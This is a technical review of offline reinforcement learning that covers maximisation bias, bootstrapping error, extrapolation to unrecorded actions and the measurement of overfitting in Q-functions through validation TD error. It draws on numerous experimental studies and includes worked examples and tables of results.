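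Their guarantee for the simple version requires the averaged product to grow with the squared value error. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this condition always holds on stationary data from the target policy but can fail on other data. The condition fails in the two-state example because the only recorded TD error is zero, so its product with any critic is also zero. Weighting the transitions to resemble the target policy's visits does not help, because no weight can restore an unrecorded transition. Before comparing scores, a team can check how often the recorded action in each next state is the one the candidate's policy would take. If this is rare, the TD errors contain little information about which candidate is right.

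## How sampling noise grows through bootstrapping and the choice of the best action

A Q-function can be wrong even when its dataset contains no randomness, and real datasets contain plenty. The learner compares its noisy value estimates to choose the best action, then uses the highest estimate to build the targets for earlier decisions. Noise that would average out in an ordinary regression can therefore push many values in the same direction.

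### The decision problem implied by the sample

Suppose the Q-function is a table and fitted Q-iteration runs until the values stop changing. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the result is the optimal Q-function for a substitute MDP, in which next states occur with their frequencies in the dataset. With a discount factor of 0.9, 100 iterations reduce the distance to that solution to less than 0.003% of its initial value. Further training only brings the table closer to the solution of the wrong MDP. At convergence, the TD errors average zero at every recorded state-action pair.

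Fujimoto and colleagues also derive how far the answer lies from the truth. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $e(s,a)$ be the value in the substitute world minus the true value. Let $p$ be the true probabilities, $\hat p$ the recorded frequencies and $\hat V$ the state values in the substitute world. Then

$$e(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \left(\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\right)\left(r + \gamma \hat V(s')\right) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e(s',\pi(s'))$$

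The first sum is the sampling error at the pair itself, and the second is the error carried back from later states. On the toy ward, a chance ninth recovery among the ten vasopressor patients makes the first sum 0.1 × 90 = 9. The record for fluids alone matches the true percentages exactly, so its first sum is zero. But 30% of those patients still have low pressure at the next step, where the doctor gives the overrated vasopressor. The estimate for fluids alone is therefore too high by 0.9 × 0.3 × 9, or about 2.4 points.

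### How the maximum turns noise into overestimation

With a fixed policy, luck can push these errors up or down. Choosing the best action tilts them upwards.

Suppose a safe action has a value of 0.5, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the safe action is better. If the dataset contains three trials of the risky action, its estimated value exceeds 0.5 whenever two or three of them succeed, which happens with probability 3 × 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.027 = 0.216. With 30 trials, the risky action needs at least 16 successes to look better, and the probability falls to about 0.006.

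Adding more risky actions raises the chance that at least one looks better than the safe action. With ten such risky actions and three trials of each, the chance that none of them does is 0.784 to the tenth power, or about 9%.

| Risky actions | Trials of each | Chance that a risky action looks best | Average estimate of the best value | Average true value of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
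| 1 | 3 | 21.6% | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 91% | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 30 | 6% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Each risky action's estimate averages 0.3 over possible datasets, so each estimate is unbiased. Their maximum is biased upward because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high by chance, an effect called maximisation bias. Selecting the action with the highest estimate is similar to selecting a function in regression, where the fitted function's low training error is also partly due to chance.

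van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that the bias does not depend on where the errors come from. Take a state with $m$ actions of equal true value, and estimates whose errors add up to zero but have a mean square of $C$. The highest estimate is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With two actions, for example, the errors must be $+x$ and $-x$, and the maximum always picks the first.

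According to an older result by Thrun and Schwartz, if there are $m$ actions and the errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, a target is too high by up to $\gamma\varepsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. For the 25 treatments in the sepsis data, with errors of up to 10 points and a discount factor of 0.99, that is about 9 points. With only two treatments it would be about 3.

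Double Q-learning, the standard correction, picks the action with one set of estimates and takes its value from a second set, fitted to different transitions. In the case of ten risky actions, a second set with three more trials of each would lower the average estimate from 0.73 to 0.32, the true average value of the chosen actions. The learner would still choose a risky action 91% of the time, because the second set changes only the value estimate. Improving the choice would require basing it on more trials.

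### How far the error travels

The decision now repeats as a patient passes through a long series of different states. Each state offers the safe action and ten risky ones, with three recorded trials of each risky action. The next state doesn't depend on the action chosen. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the safe action is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

A surplus in a single state shrinks as the backups pass it back to earlier decisions. The average surplus of 0.23 becomes 0.21 one step earlier and 0.08 ten steps earlier. But here every state adds its own surplus to the one passed back from the next state. The estimated value of the run averages 0.73/(1 − 0.9) = 7.3, but a policy that follows the estimates collects only about 3.2.

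As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, overestimation does not harm the policy if it is the same everywhere, because the ranking of actions is preserved. It does harm when it differs between states. Suppose an earlier decision offers a second route, on which every state has one well-recorded action with a reward of 0.4, for a total of 4. The learner chooses the run instead, partly because poor estimates put the run's value at 7.3, although its later choices there will yield only 3.2.

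Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write this accumulation as a recursion. Let $\zeta_k$ be the largest value error at any state-action pair after round $k$, and $\delta_k$ the largest distance between the function fitted in round $k$ and the exact Bellman backup of the previous one. In terms of these maxima,

$$\zeta_k \le \delta_k + \gamma\,\zeta_{k-1}$$

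If no round adds more than $\delta$ of error, the total cannot exceed $\delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run. The multiplier $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. The corresponding bound on the resulting policy's lost reward contains $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, because a policy that acts on wrong values can lose a little at every later step. This term is 90 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

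How much error accumulates depends more on the number of bootstraps than on the number of steps. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates sequences of $k$ actions at a time, and its bound multiplies each round's own error by $1/(1-\gamma^k)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this factor is about 10.5 for sequences of ten actions, compared with 100 for single actions. However, each target is noisier because it includes the randomness of ten steps.

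One deep-learning experiment suggests that accepting more variance to reduce bootstrapping bias can be worthwhile. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed the components of an agent one at a time. Replacing 16-step targets with one-step targets lowered the score the most, from 2.79 to 1.05. The experimenters infer that the bias from bootstrapping was much larger than the extra variance from the 16-step targets.

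### Actions that the record never shows

The limit of $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ applies only if the error is at most $\delta$ at every state-action pair, but nothing in training keeps the error small at pairs that no transition covers. An out-of-distribution action is one that rarely or never appears in the dataset in a given state, so the network has to infer its value from other pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

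The target takes the maximum over all actions, whether or not the dataset records them in that state. In the ward with ten patient states and 25 treatments, 500 transitions left each pair a 13.5% chance of being missing, so a given state has about a 97% chance of lacking at least one treatment. Nearly every target therefore uses the highest of a set of values that includes at least one with no data behind it.

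Van Hasselt and colleagues produced this overestimation without any noise. They gave ten actions the same true value in every state and fitted a separate polynomial to each action, using exact values at a few whole-number states. The sample for each action left out a different pair of neighbouring states. In almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. A more flexible polynomial fitted the sampled points better but was less accurate between them, and it produced larger overestimates.

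At a recorded state-action pair, the error comes from noise in the targets, so it shrinks with more visits, and held-out transitions can reveal it. An unrecorded pair has no targets, so more transitions from the same doctors may not reduce its error, and held-out transitions may not reveal it.

Kumar and colleagues saw this in HalfCheetah when they trained a standard algorithm on increasing amounts of expert data. At every dataset size, the policy earned negative returns while its estimated values were enormous. They remark that the failure looks like overfitting at first, but more data did not fix it.

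Fujimoto and colleagues had found much the same in Hopper with datasets of about a million transitions. When they trained two identical agents at the same time on the same transitions, all collected by the second agent, the first did much worse in every trial. An agent trained on expert data soon came to prefer actions no expert had taken, and its value estimates diverged.

A small sample makes both kinds of error worse. It leaves fewer visits to average at each recorded state-action pair and more pairs unrecorded, with fewer neighbours from which a network can extrapolate. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the last point with a simple regression whose predictions cluster more closely around the true values as the number of observations grows.

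Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, measured the effect on Atari games by training on smaller and smaller fractions of the data. A double Q-learning network's overestimation became severe as the dataset shrank. They conclude that extrapolation caused more of this overestimation than maximisation bias did, since double Q-learning should remove most of that bias.

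### The passive-learner experiment

Researchers disagree about how much of this damage comes from bootstrapping. Kumar and colleagues consider it central, arguing that an action's overestimated value enters a target, which raises another estimate and spreads the error. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes an experiment designed to test such explanations.

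"The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes an experiment in which two double Q-learning networks with the same architecture were trained on Atari games. The active network played the games and learned from the resulting data. The passive network never acted during training, but it received the same batches of transitions in the same order. Only their random initial weights differed. The passive network usually failed to learn a good policy from data that were sufficient for the active one. Across 57 games, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average after 100 million steps.

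Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether the passive network failed because of its own poor targets. They gave it the active network's targets instead, so that both networks fitted the same values. The passive network stopped overestimating relative to the active one, but most of the gap in scores remained on all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

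A harder test started the passive network as an exact copy of a trained one. The original stopped learning but kept playing to generate data, and the copy continued training on that data. The copy's performance collapsed. Removing the maximum from the targets did not prevent the collapse, and neither did replacing bootstrapping with ordinary regression on the rewards that followed. The copy estimated the values of the usual actions accurately but made large errors on the unusual ones. Some of those errors were overestimates, and the policy acted on them.

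Other variations gave consistent results. Additional updates on the same data made the passive network worse, while more random exploration by the active player narrowed the gap. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive network's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports a related pattern for agents that learn a simulator of their environment. Passive agents did especially badly on expert-only data and better when the data also included weaker play. In two robot tasks, their performance declined as the simulator began to overfit.

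The experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues shows that a network can fail without bootstrapping, but it doesn't show that bootstrapping is harmless on a small dataset. The main runs lasted 200 million steps, with a million recent transitions in memory, so noise in the targets had many chances to average out. With only three trials per action, choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors overestimated actions, even where the network doesn't need to extrapolate, and bootstrapping carries the inflated values to earlier states.

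Bootstrapping is also necessary for the most extreme failure, in which the values grow without limit. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calls the mechanism self-excitation. An update that raises the estimate at a recorded pair also raises the estimate at the next pair, because the network generalises. If the target rises by more than the estimate, the TD error grows and the next update is larger, much as in the two-state example that diverged.

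For a whole dataset, they express this condition as the sign of one number, computed from how strongly updates at the recorded pairs affect the pairs in the targets. In one run, they used data from steps 450 to 500 to predict that the values would become infinite at step 605, and training crashed there. The analysis leaves out target networks, which slow the growth of the values.

Yue and colleagues could stop the divergence by changing how the network generalises, without constraining the policy to stay near recorded actions. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), keeping the policy near recorded actions greatly reduced divergence but did not eliminate it. Yue and colleagues blame the network's generalisation for runaway values, which require bootstrapping, while Ostrovski and colleagues blame it for poor choices among badly estimated actions, which can occur without bootstrapping.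 Target quality also matters in its own right, since the passive networks in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* had a higher validation TD error when their targets came from a small network.

### One improvement step against many

If repeated maximisation amplifies errors, a learner could maximise only once. It first estimates the Q-function of the behaviour policy using the recorded next actions, so the targets never depend on the value of an unrecorded action. It then improves on that policy once.

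On the fork described earlier, suppose the recorded decisions try all eleven actions in the run equally often. The behaviour policy earns about 0.32 per step there, so the one-step method values the run at 3.2 and takes the other route, worth 4. Repeated improvement always enters the run:

| Trials of each risky action | Reward with one improvement step | Reward with repeated improvement |
|---|---|---|
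| 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

Using one step works better when there are few trials because the inflated estimates do not affect it as they do the alternative, but it works worse when there are many because it never estimates how good the run could be under better decisions.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found both outcomes in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. They compared one step with several full rounds of evaluation and improvement, and with an iterative version that alternates tiny updates of the Q-function and the policy. All three used the same penalty for departing from the behaviour policy, with six settings, ten training runs and 100 test episodes per run. Averaged over three simulated robots, the scores were:

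| Source of the data | One step | Several full rounds | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random actions | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Repeating the step did better than a single step only on the random data, which cover many actions but come from a policy too poor for one step to improve enough. In HalfCheetah, mixing a small share of data from the partly trained policy into the random data was enough to put the one-step method ahead.

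One explanation starts from the fact that a Q-function's value error is the discounted sum of its Bellman errors along the policy's path, so these errors act like extra rewards. If the same dataset produces roughly the same errors for every policy, each round of policy improvement finds a policy that collects more of them.

A gridworld with one good state and many bad ones with noisy rewards shows how sampling noise grows. In a dataset of 100 trajectories of 100 steps, a few bad states look good by chance, and later rounds of training steer the policy towards them. In HalfCheetah, the iterative method's Q-function overestimated the values of its policies. Q-functions trained from scratch on separate data did not show that bias, although their squared errors also grew as the policy moved away from the data. Reusing the same transitions therefore does harm beyond what a shift in the policy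 would cause.

The Atari experiment by Gulcehre and colleagues is more relevant to small datasets because it varied the amount of data. Their one-step method and double Q-learning scored similarly on the full data, but the one-step method did considerably better on small subsets. Regression on the observed returns, which avoids bootstrapping altogether, performed poorly even on the full data.

One-step and repeated methods are less distinct than these comparisons suggest. In *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues prove that, under assumptions such as deterministic dynamics, a repeated method that penalizes its Q-values with a coefficient of 1 reaches the same policy as one-step learning. In experiments, Brandfonbrener and colleagues similarly found that their three methods performed almost alike under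 strong penalties.

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, from September 2026, repeats a different part of the process. A setting $T$ controls how far a policy may move from the recorded actions in pursuit of higher estimated values. The experimenters either spent all of $T$ in one step or divided it among up to four policies, each anchored to the one before. Only the first policy supplies next actions for the targets, so the later steps never enter the bootstrapping. Over nine D4RL datasets, 18 values of $T$ and four training runs each, the average scores were:

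| Range of $T$ | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

When $T$ was above 1.5, the one-step policy scored below 20 in 54% of the combinations of dataset and setting, compared with 25% for the four-step policy. The four-step policy's greater tolerance of poor settings is useful offline, where a team can't test settings on patients. Its advantage is smaller when $T$ is well chosen. When the experimenters picked $T$ on two robots and tested it on the third, the four-step policy averaged 78.4 and the one-step policy 74.8.

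Much of the gain was already present in the first policy of the chain. In the middle range of $T$, that policy averaged about 70 on its own, against 42 for the policy that took the whole distance in one step. The first policy was allowed only a quarter of $T$, so it stayed closer to the recorded actions, and it was the only policy whose actions were used to compute the targets. Anchoring each policy to its predecessor does not explain the gain, because anchoring the last three policies to the first in a control experiment changed the average score by less than a point.

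## Measuring overfitting in trained Q-functions

The experiments with passive networks and repeated improvement evaluated a Q-function by its policy's score or by how much it overestimated values, neither of which measures the generalisation gap. The obvious way to estimate that gap is to track the TD error on held-out transitions, called the validation TD error. Moving targets make this error hard to interpret, and several studies of overfitting measured something else.

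### Why a rising validation error is ambiguous

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the targets for held-out transitions, and the noise in those targets, change with the learner's Q-function.

Take again the treatment that leads one patient in ten to a good state, with three recorded visits and a discount factor of 0.9. When the learner values the good state at 10 and the bad one at 0, the fitted entry has an average empirical TD error of 4.86 and an average expected TD error of 9.72. Early in training, the learner may still value the good state at 1. Every target is then a tenth of the size, and every squared error a hundredth:

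| Situation | Empirical TD error | Expected TD error | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good state valued at 1 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.049 | 2 |
| Good state valued at 10 | 4.86 | 9.72 | 4.86 | 2 |
| Valued at 10, and a poor fit adds 50 to both errors | 54.86 | 59.72 | 4.86 | 1.09 |

The gap is a hundred times as large in the second row as in the first only because the scale of the values changed. The learner has the same three patients and fits them in the same way.

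Dividing the held-out error by the training error removes the scale. When the prediction is the mean of $n$ targets, the ratio of the average errors is $(n+1)/(n-1)$, which is 2 after three visits and 1.07 after 30. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) uses such a ratio to measure overfitting, with 5,000 new held-out transitions for every 10,000 training transitions, and takes a value close to 1 to mean little or no overfitting. But as the last row of the table shows, a network with large errors on both training and held-out data has a ratio near 1 even when the gap between the two errors is as large as before.

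Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* that an agent that earns more reward usually has larger TD errors. If several agents each collect their own data, the one with the lowest validation TD error may therefore be the one that has learned least. A fair comparison of Q-functions has to use the same targets for each, or at least the same data.

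### One sequence of targets for every sample size

Fu and colleagues gave the same targets to networks trained on different numbers of sampled transitions. They first ran ordinary training in their small, exactly solvable environments and saved the sequence of Q-functions it produced. Then, for each saved Q-function, they computed targets and fitted networks to them using different numbers of transitions. Changes in the held-out error therefore could not come from changes in the targets. Since they knew the transition probabilities, they could also replace the noisy held-out targets with exact Bellman backups.

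Training on more transitions lowered the held-out error. The error was lowest with a replay buffer, which stores all the transitions collected so far, even though the buffer included data from many older policies and the test data came only from the current one. Fu and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting and wider coverage of the state space.

They also varied the number of gradient steps per transition in a version of fitted Q-iteration that collected 32 new transitions per round. An intermediate number gave the highest returns. With too few steps the agent learned slowly, and with too many it could improve quickly at first and then overfit.

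If the extra steps cause the harm, stopping earlier should prevent it. To see how much this could help, the experimenters ran each regression to convergence and then went back to the intermediate network with the lowest expected Bellman error, or the highest return. Both criteria require the true environment, so no one can do this with real data. Even with this advantage, the improvement was modest.

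Large networks did best despite overfitting. Small networks had a different problem. Even without sampling error, fitted Q-iteration often ended well short of the best approximation to $Q^*$ that the small network could represent. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network has to represent every intermediate Q-function as well as the final one, which is what Bellman completeness means in practice. The two smallest networks they tried, with layers of 4 and 16 units, also scored slightly higher when the targets moved slowly. For larger networks, fast-moving targets were as good or better in most cases.

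This evidence is clean, but it comes from an easier problem than the one a hospital faces. An offline learner computes its targets with a function already fitted to the same transitions, so it probably overfits more than these experiments suggest.

### More updates on the same data

The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient steps an agent takes for each transition it collects. A higher ratio should let the agent learn more from each transition, but scores often fall. Li and colleagues investigated why. In their main test, they used ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20 on fish-swim, a simulated swimming task where scores fell most.

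The experimenters trained new agents on transitions from one strong agent's run, adding the data gradually in its original order. High ratios still lowered the scores, so poor exploration could not be the whole explanation. High ratios also lowered the scores when the experimenters shuffled the transitions, which kept the data distribution constant over time. Overestimation did not explain the drop either. It usually shows up as a growing gap between the estimated values of the policy's own actions and those of the recorded actions, but on fish-swim this gap hardly changed while performance got worse.

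The validation TD error did change. It rose with the ratio, while the training TD error fell, except at a ratio of 20. To test whether the pattern was useful, the experimenters chose among the four ratios at regular intervals, each time taking the one with the lowest value of some measure. They then recorded where the chosen agent's return ranked among the four, with 1 the best and 4 the worst:

| Measure used to choose | Average rank, fish-swim | Average rank, seven tasks |
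|---|---|---|
| Validation TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Bias of the values against actual returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Gap between policy actions and recorded actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |

A random choice would average 2.5. On fish-swim, the validation TD error was clearly the best guide and the training TD error was almost useless. Over all seven tasks, the validation error led the next two measures by about 0.09, but each figure had a standard error of about 0.05, so the ranking of those three is uncertain.

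Li and colleagues then used the measure to guide training. They ran five agents on one shared buffer, each with a different technique for regularizing its network, and favoured the agent with the lowest validation TD error when choosing which one acted. Across 13 tasks, this procedure had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, against 3.60 for the best single technique. On fish-swim, choosing by training TD error instead selected the agent with no regularization. Choosing by validation error settled on the wrong technique on one task, acrobot-swingup.

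These results make the validation TD error a useful warning sign, but Li and colleagues state that it cannot directly establish overfitting, because the training objective keeps changing. They also state that the effect may occur together with errors on unrecorded actions or result from them.

### TD-overfitting

*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, by Preston Fu, Oleh Rybkin and colleagues, offers another explanation for a high validation error. It studies how to divide a computing budget between larger networks and more updates in online learning, where agents keep collecting data. The researchers varied the width of the Q-network from 256 to 4,096 units per layer, the update-to-data ratio from 1 to 8, and the batch size (the number of transitions averaged over in each gradient step) from 4 to 4,096.

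To collect validation data, they ran a second copy of each environment with a different random seed. The current policy acted in this copy from time to time, and those transitions went into a separate buffer that the learner never trained on. The training and validation buffers therefore held experience from the same sequence of policies.

They report the errors in most detail for h1-crawl, in which a simulated humanoid robot learns to crawl. Wider networks had lower training and validation errors, so there was no sign of the usual overfitting. Larger batches lowered the training error at every width, but at widths of 256 and 512 the validation error levelled off or rose as the batches grew. Wider networks could use larger batches before this happened.

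The experimenters call this effect TD-overfitting. They distinguish it from memorisation because large networks memorise more easily, whereas here the small networks suffered. They explain that a small network has limited capacity and must use the same internal features for many state-action pairs, so fitting the targets of some transitions disturbs the estimates for others. The next refresh of the target network then spreads the disturbance to the targets, including those of held-out transitions. Small batches protect the network because they average out less of the noise in the gradient than large batches do, so each step follows the poor targets less closely.

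To test this, they trained a second Q-network alongside the main one. They call it a passive critic, "critic" being the usual name for a Q-network that guides a policy. The passive critic fitted the main network's targets but had no influence on those targets or on the data. This made it possible to vary the capacity of the network doing the fitting separately from the quality of the targets:

| Main network (supplies targets) | Passive critic | Validation TD error of the passive critic |
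|---|---|---|
| 512 units | 2,048 units | Rose or fell slowly during training |
| 2,048 units | 512 or 1,024 units | Fell during training |

Widening the passive critic helped a little, but widening the network that supplied the targets helped much more. A passive critic smaller than the main network sometimes fitted its targets poorly, but this did less harm than poor targets.

One might still suspect memorisation, because a larger batch also means that the learner reuses each transition more often. Over a whole run, a transition enters the training batches on average as many times as the update-to-data ratio multiplied by the batch size. If reuse were the limit, raising the ratio from 1 to 8 should cut the best batch size to an eighth. The formula that the experimenters fitted to their h1-crawl results gives a much smaller reduction:

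| Parameters in the Q-network | Best batch size, ratio 1 | Best batch size, ratio 8 | Average uses per transition, ratio 1 | Average uses per transition, ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 135 | 72 | 135 | 580 |
| 10 million | 899 | 482 | 899 | 3,860 |
| 100 million | 1,577 | 845 | 1,577 | 6,760 |

At the higher ratio, the best setting reuses each transition about four times as often. The formula has an average error of about 49% over four tasks, but the pattern does not look like a fixed limit on reuse. Larger networks also do best with more reuse, the opposite of what one would expect if they were memorising.

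Another of their results fits the explanation less well. If moving targets hurt small networks in particular, then refreshing the target network faster should raise validation error more in small networks than in large ones. The experimenters tried refresh rates from 0.0005 to 0.2. Training and validation error both tended to rise with the rate, but network size had no strong effect on how much they rose.

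The comparison across widths also has a flaw that Li and colleagues avoided. Each agent collected its own data, so the validation errors of different widths were measured on different transitions. This flaw probably works against the finding that larger networks had smaller TD errors, because larger networks also learned faster, and agents with higher returns usually have larger TD errors.

None of this rules out memorisation on a small fixed dataset. An online agent receives new transitions throughout training, and the experimenters note that their networks rarely fitted the targets fully, because the targets kept changing. An offline learner with 5,000 transitions gets no new data, and its targets can become stable enough for a large network to fit them exactly.

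### Actions that the validation set also lacks

Held-out transitions test the Q-function only on recorded actions. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, also tested it on actions the current policy preferred. They trained an agent on dog walk, a difficult simulated walking task, and put 5% of its transitions into a validation buffer. At intervals, they reset the simulator to each validation state, let the current policy choose an action, and recorded what happened.

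Even at an update-to-data ratio of 1 and with the usual protections against overestimation, the TD error was higher on validation transitions than on training transitions, and higher still on transitions where the current policy had chosen the action. At ratios of 8 and 16, the network overestimated values more.

Voelcker and colleagues use "overfitting" only for the gap between training and validation data drawn from the same distribution, and call the further gap to data outside that distribution "misgeneralisation". Anyone working with a fixed dataset can observe only the first gap.

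### Small datasets and the policies they produce

Arnob, Islam and Precup (2021), in *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied the small fixed datasets that the online experiments leave out. They trained several algorithms on 5,000 to 1 million transitions from expert recordings of D4RL's simulated robots, with a million gradient updates and five random seeds each time.

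Scores fell as the dataset shrank, and the algorithms' ranking changed. TD3-BC trains its policy to choose actions with high Q-values while staying close to the recorded ones. In almost every task, it was the best offline method with a million transitions but became the worst as the dataset shrank.

To show that this was overfitting, Arnob and colleagues set aside 2,000 expert trajectories, about two million transitions. They measured the squared difference between the expert's action and the policy's action on the training data and the held-out data. With 5,000 training transitions, the training error was the lowest of any dataset size and the held-out error was the highest. The gap was widest for TD3-BC, which they attribute to the part of its objective that copies recorded actions.

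Like the validation error in *Sparse-Reg*, this measure evaluates the policy, not the Q-function, so it gives no information about the TD error. The Q-functions may also have overfitted, or they may have been adequate while the policy memorised the expert's actions.

A policy can also match the expert poorly and still perform well. The experimenters ran a method that imitates an expert but can practise in the environment. Its actions on the held-out states differed more from the expert's than the offline methods' actions did, yet it scored better.

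A million updates amount to one per transition for the full dataset and 200 per transition for the smallest, which is ten times the highest ratio that Li and colleagues tried. The results therefore mix the effects of a small sample with those of prolonged training.

### When the policy is the bottleneck

A low score does not by itself show that the Q-function has overfitted. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue that the cause is often policy extraction, the step that turns the Q-function into a policy, or the policy's failure to generalize to states that the dataset lacks.

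They separated these causes by giving the Q-function and the policy different amounts of data. If giving more data to only one of them improves the score, that one is the bottleneck. They did this for eight environments, in 15,488 training runs, using algorithms that finish training the Q-function before extracting a policy.

The table compares two ways of extracting a policy from the same Q-function. Weighted copying imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high estimated values. The alternative adjusts the policy directly to raise its Q-values, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. The one-step method evaluates the behaviour policy, and implicit Q-learning approximates the value of the best recorded action in each state. Each score is an average over all the combinations of dataset sizes:

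| Task | How the Q-function learned | Weighted copying | Direct maximisation with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | Implicit Q-learning | 99 | 191 |
| Walker, exploratory data | One step | 94 | 193 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | Implicit Q-learning | 71 | 101 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | One step | 78 | 131 |
| Kitchen | Implicit Q-learning | 80 | 86 |
| Kitchen | One step | 79 | 83 |
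| Large ant maze | Implicit Q-learning | 12 | 17 |
| Large ant maze | One step | 0 | 0 |

On the walker, changing the extraction method doubled the score, while changing how the Q-function was trained made almost no difference. The exception was the ant maze, where the only reward comes at the end of a long route and the one-step Q-function was useless with either extraction method.

Weighted copying can itself overfit because its weights grow exponentially with an action's estimated advantage. A transition with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^{2}$, so a few transitions can dominate training. On a maze dataset of 100,000 transitions, Park and colleagues found severe overfitting in the policy's loss when they set the weights to vary strongly. Someone who saw only the low scores might have attributed them to the Q-function.

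They also trained policies offline on six tasks, let them continue learning online, and measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's. During online training, this distance often stayed flat on the training states and on held-out states from the same dataset. It shrank on the states that the policy itself visited, and the distance on those states best predicted the score. They then froze the Q-function and, only at test time, moved each action slightly in the direction that raised its Q-value. This improved the scores on many tasks, so the Q-function must have contained useful information that the policy had not learned.

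More recently, in *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) trained networks to reproduce value estimates that were deliberately too low for a two-jointed robot arm. They trained on four positions of the arm, a quarter turn apart, and tested on others. If the error was the same in all four positions, the policy could stay close to optimal even when the estimates were too low by ten times the maximum return. If the error broke that symmetry, larger errors made the policy worse. They also added rotated copies of the data when training two offline algorithms. This helped most when they used the copies during policy extraction, to make the policy act consistently across rotations. A large value error therefore does not imply a bad policy, nor does the converse hold.

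Park and colleagues' results make low scores weaker evidence of overfitted Q-functions, but they do not show that Q-functions trained on small datasets are sound. Their algorithms learn values only from recorded actions, which avoids overestimating unrecorded ones. When they set the penalty low, so that the policy relied more on the Q-function, the amount of data for the Q-function became the bottleneck in one maze task. The smallest dataset in that task had 100,000 transitions, twenty times as many as the smallest that Arnob and colleagues used.

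The two studies also have conflicting results on policy extraction. TD3-BC uses the same kind of objective that Park and colleagues recommend, including for scarce data, yet it did worst in Arnob and colleagues' tests on 5,000 expert transitions. Tuning could explain the difference, since Park and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each dataset size, while Arnob and colleagues used default settings. The data could also explain it, because expert recordings show few alternatives to the expert's own actions, which makes it hard to learn a Q-function that ranks actions. Neither study reports a TD error, so their experiments can't separate these explanations.

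### Both errors on one fixed dataset

Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, compared the empirical mean squared Bellman error on a fixed set of transitions with the true error, which they could compute in small environments with known transition probabilities. They estimated the value of each state under a single policy, using a network with a fixed random first layer. They fitted only the output weights, using a regularised matrix formula instead of gradient descent.

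One of their tests used Taxi, a small grid game, with 5,000 transitions that covered 310 different states. As they added weights to the network, the true error fell, rose to a peak where the number of weights was about equal to the number of visited states, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The empirical error had no such peak, so an experimenter with only the dataset could not have detected the peak in the true error.

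The inclusion of target noise in the empirical error cannot explain the peak, because the peak occurred in the true error, which excludes that noise. Stronger regularisation and a dataset with fewer unvisited states each reduced the peak. The gap between the two errors closed as the number of unvisited states approached zero.

This is direct evidence of overfitting on a small fixed dataset, but for a simple model. The policy never changes and the targets contain no maximum, so nothing steers the learner towards overrated actions. The data also come from the policy under evaluation. The other experiments have more realistic learners and less direct measurements:

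| Study | Training data | Comparison of training and held-out TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Brellmann and colleagues | Fixed, 5,000 transitions in Taxi | Yes, for a linear value function |
| Fu and colleagues | Samples of varying size in each round | Exact held-out error, with shared targets |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed record, released gradually | Yes, for deep networks |
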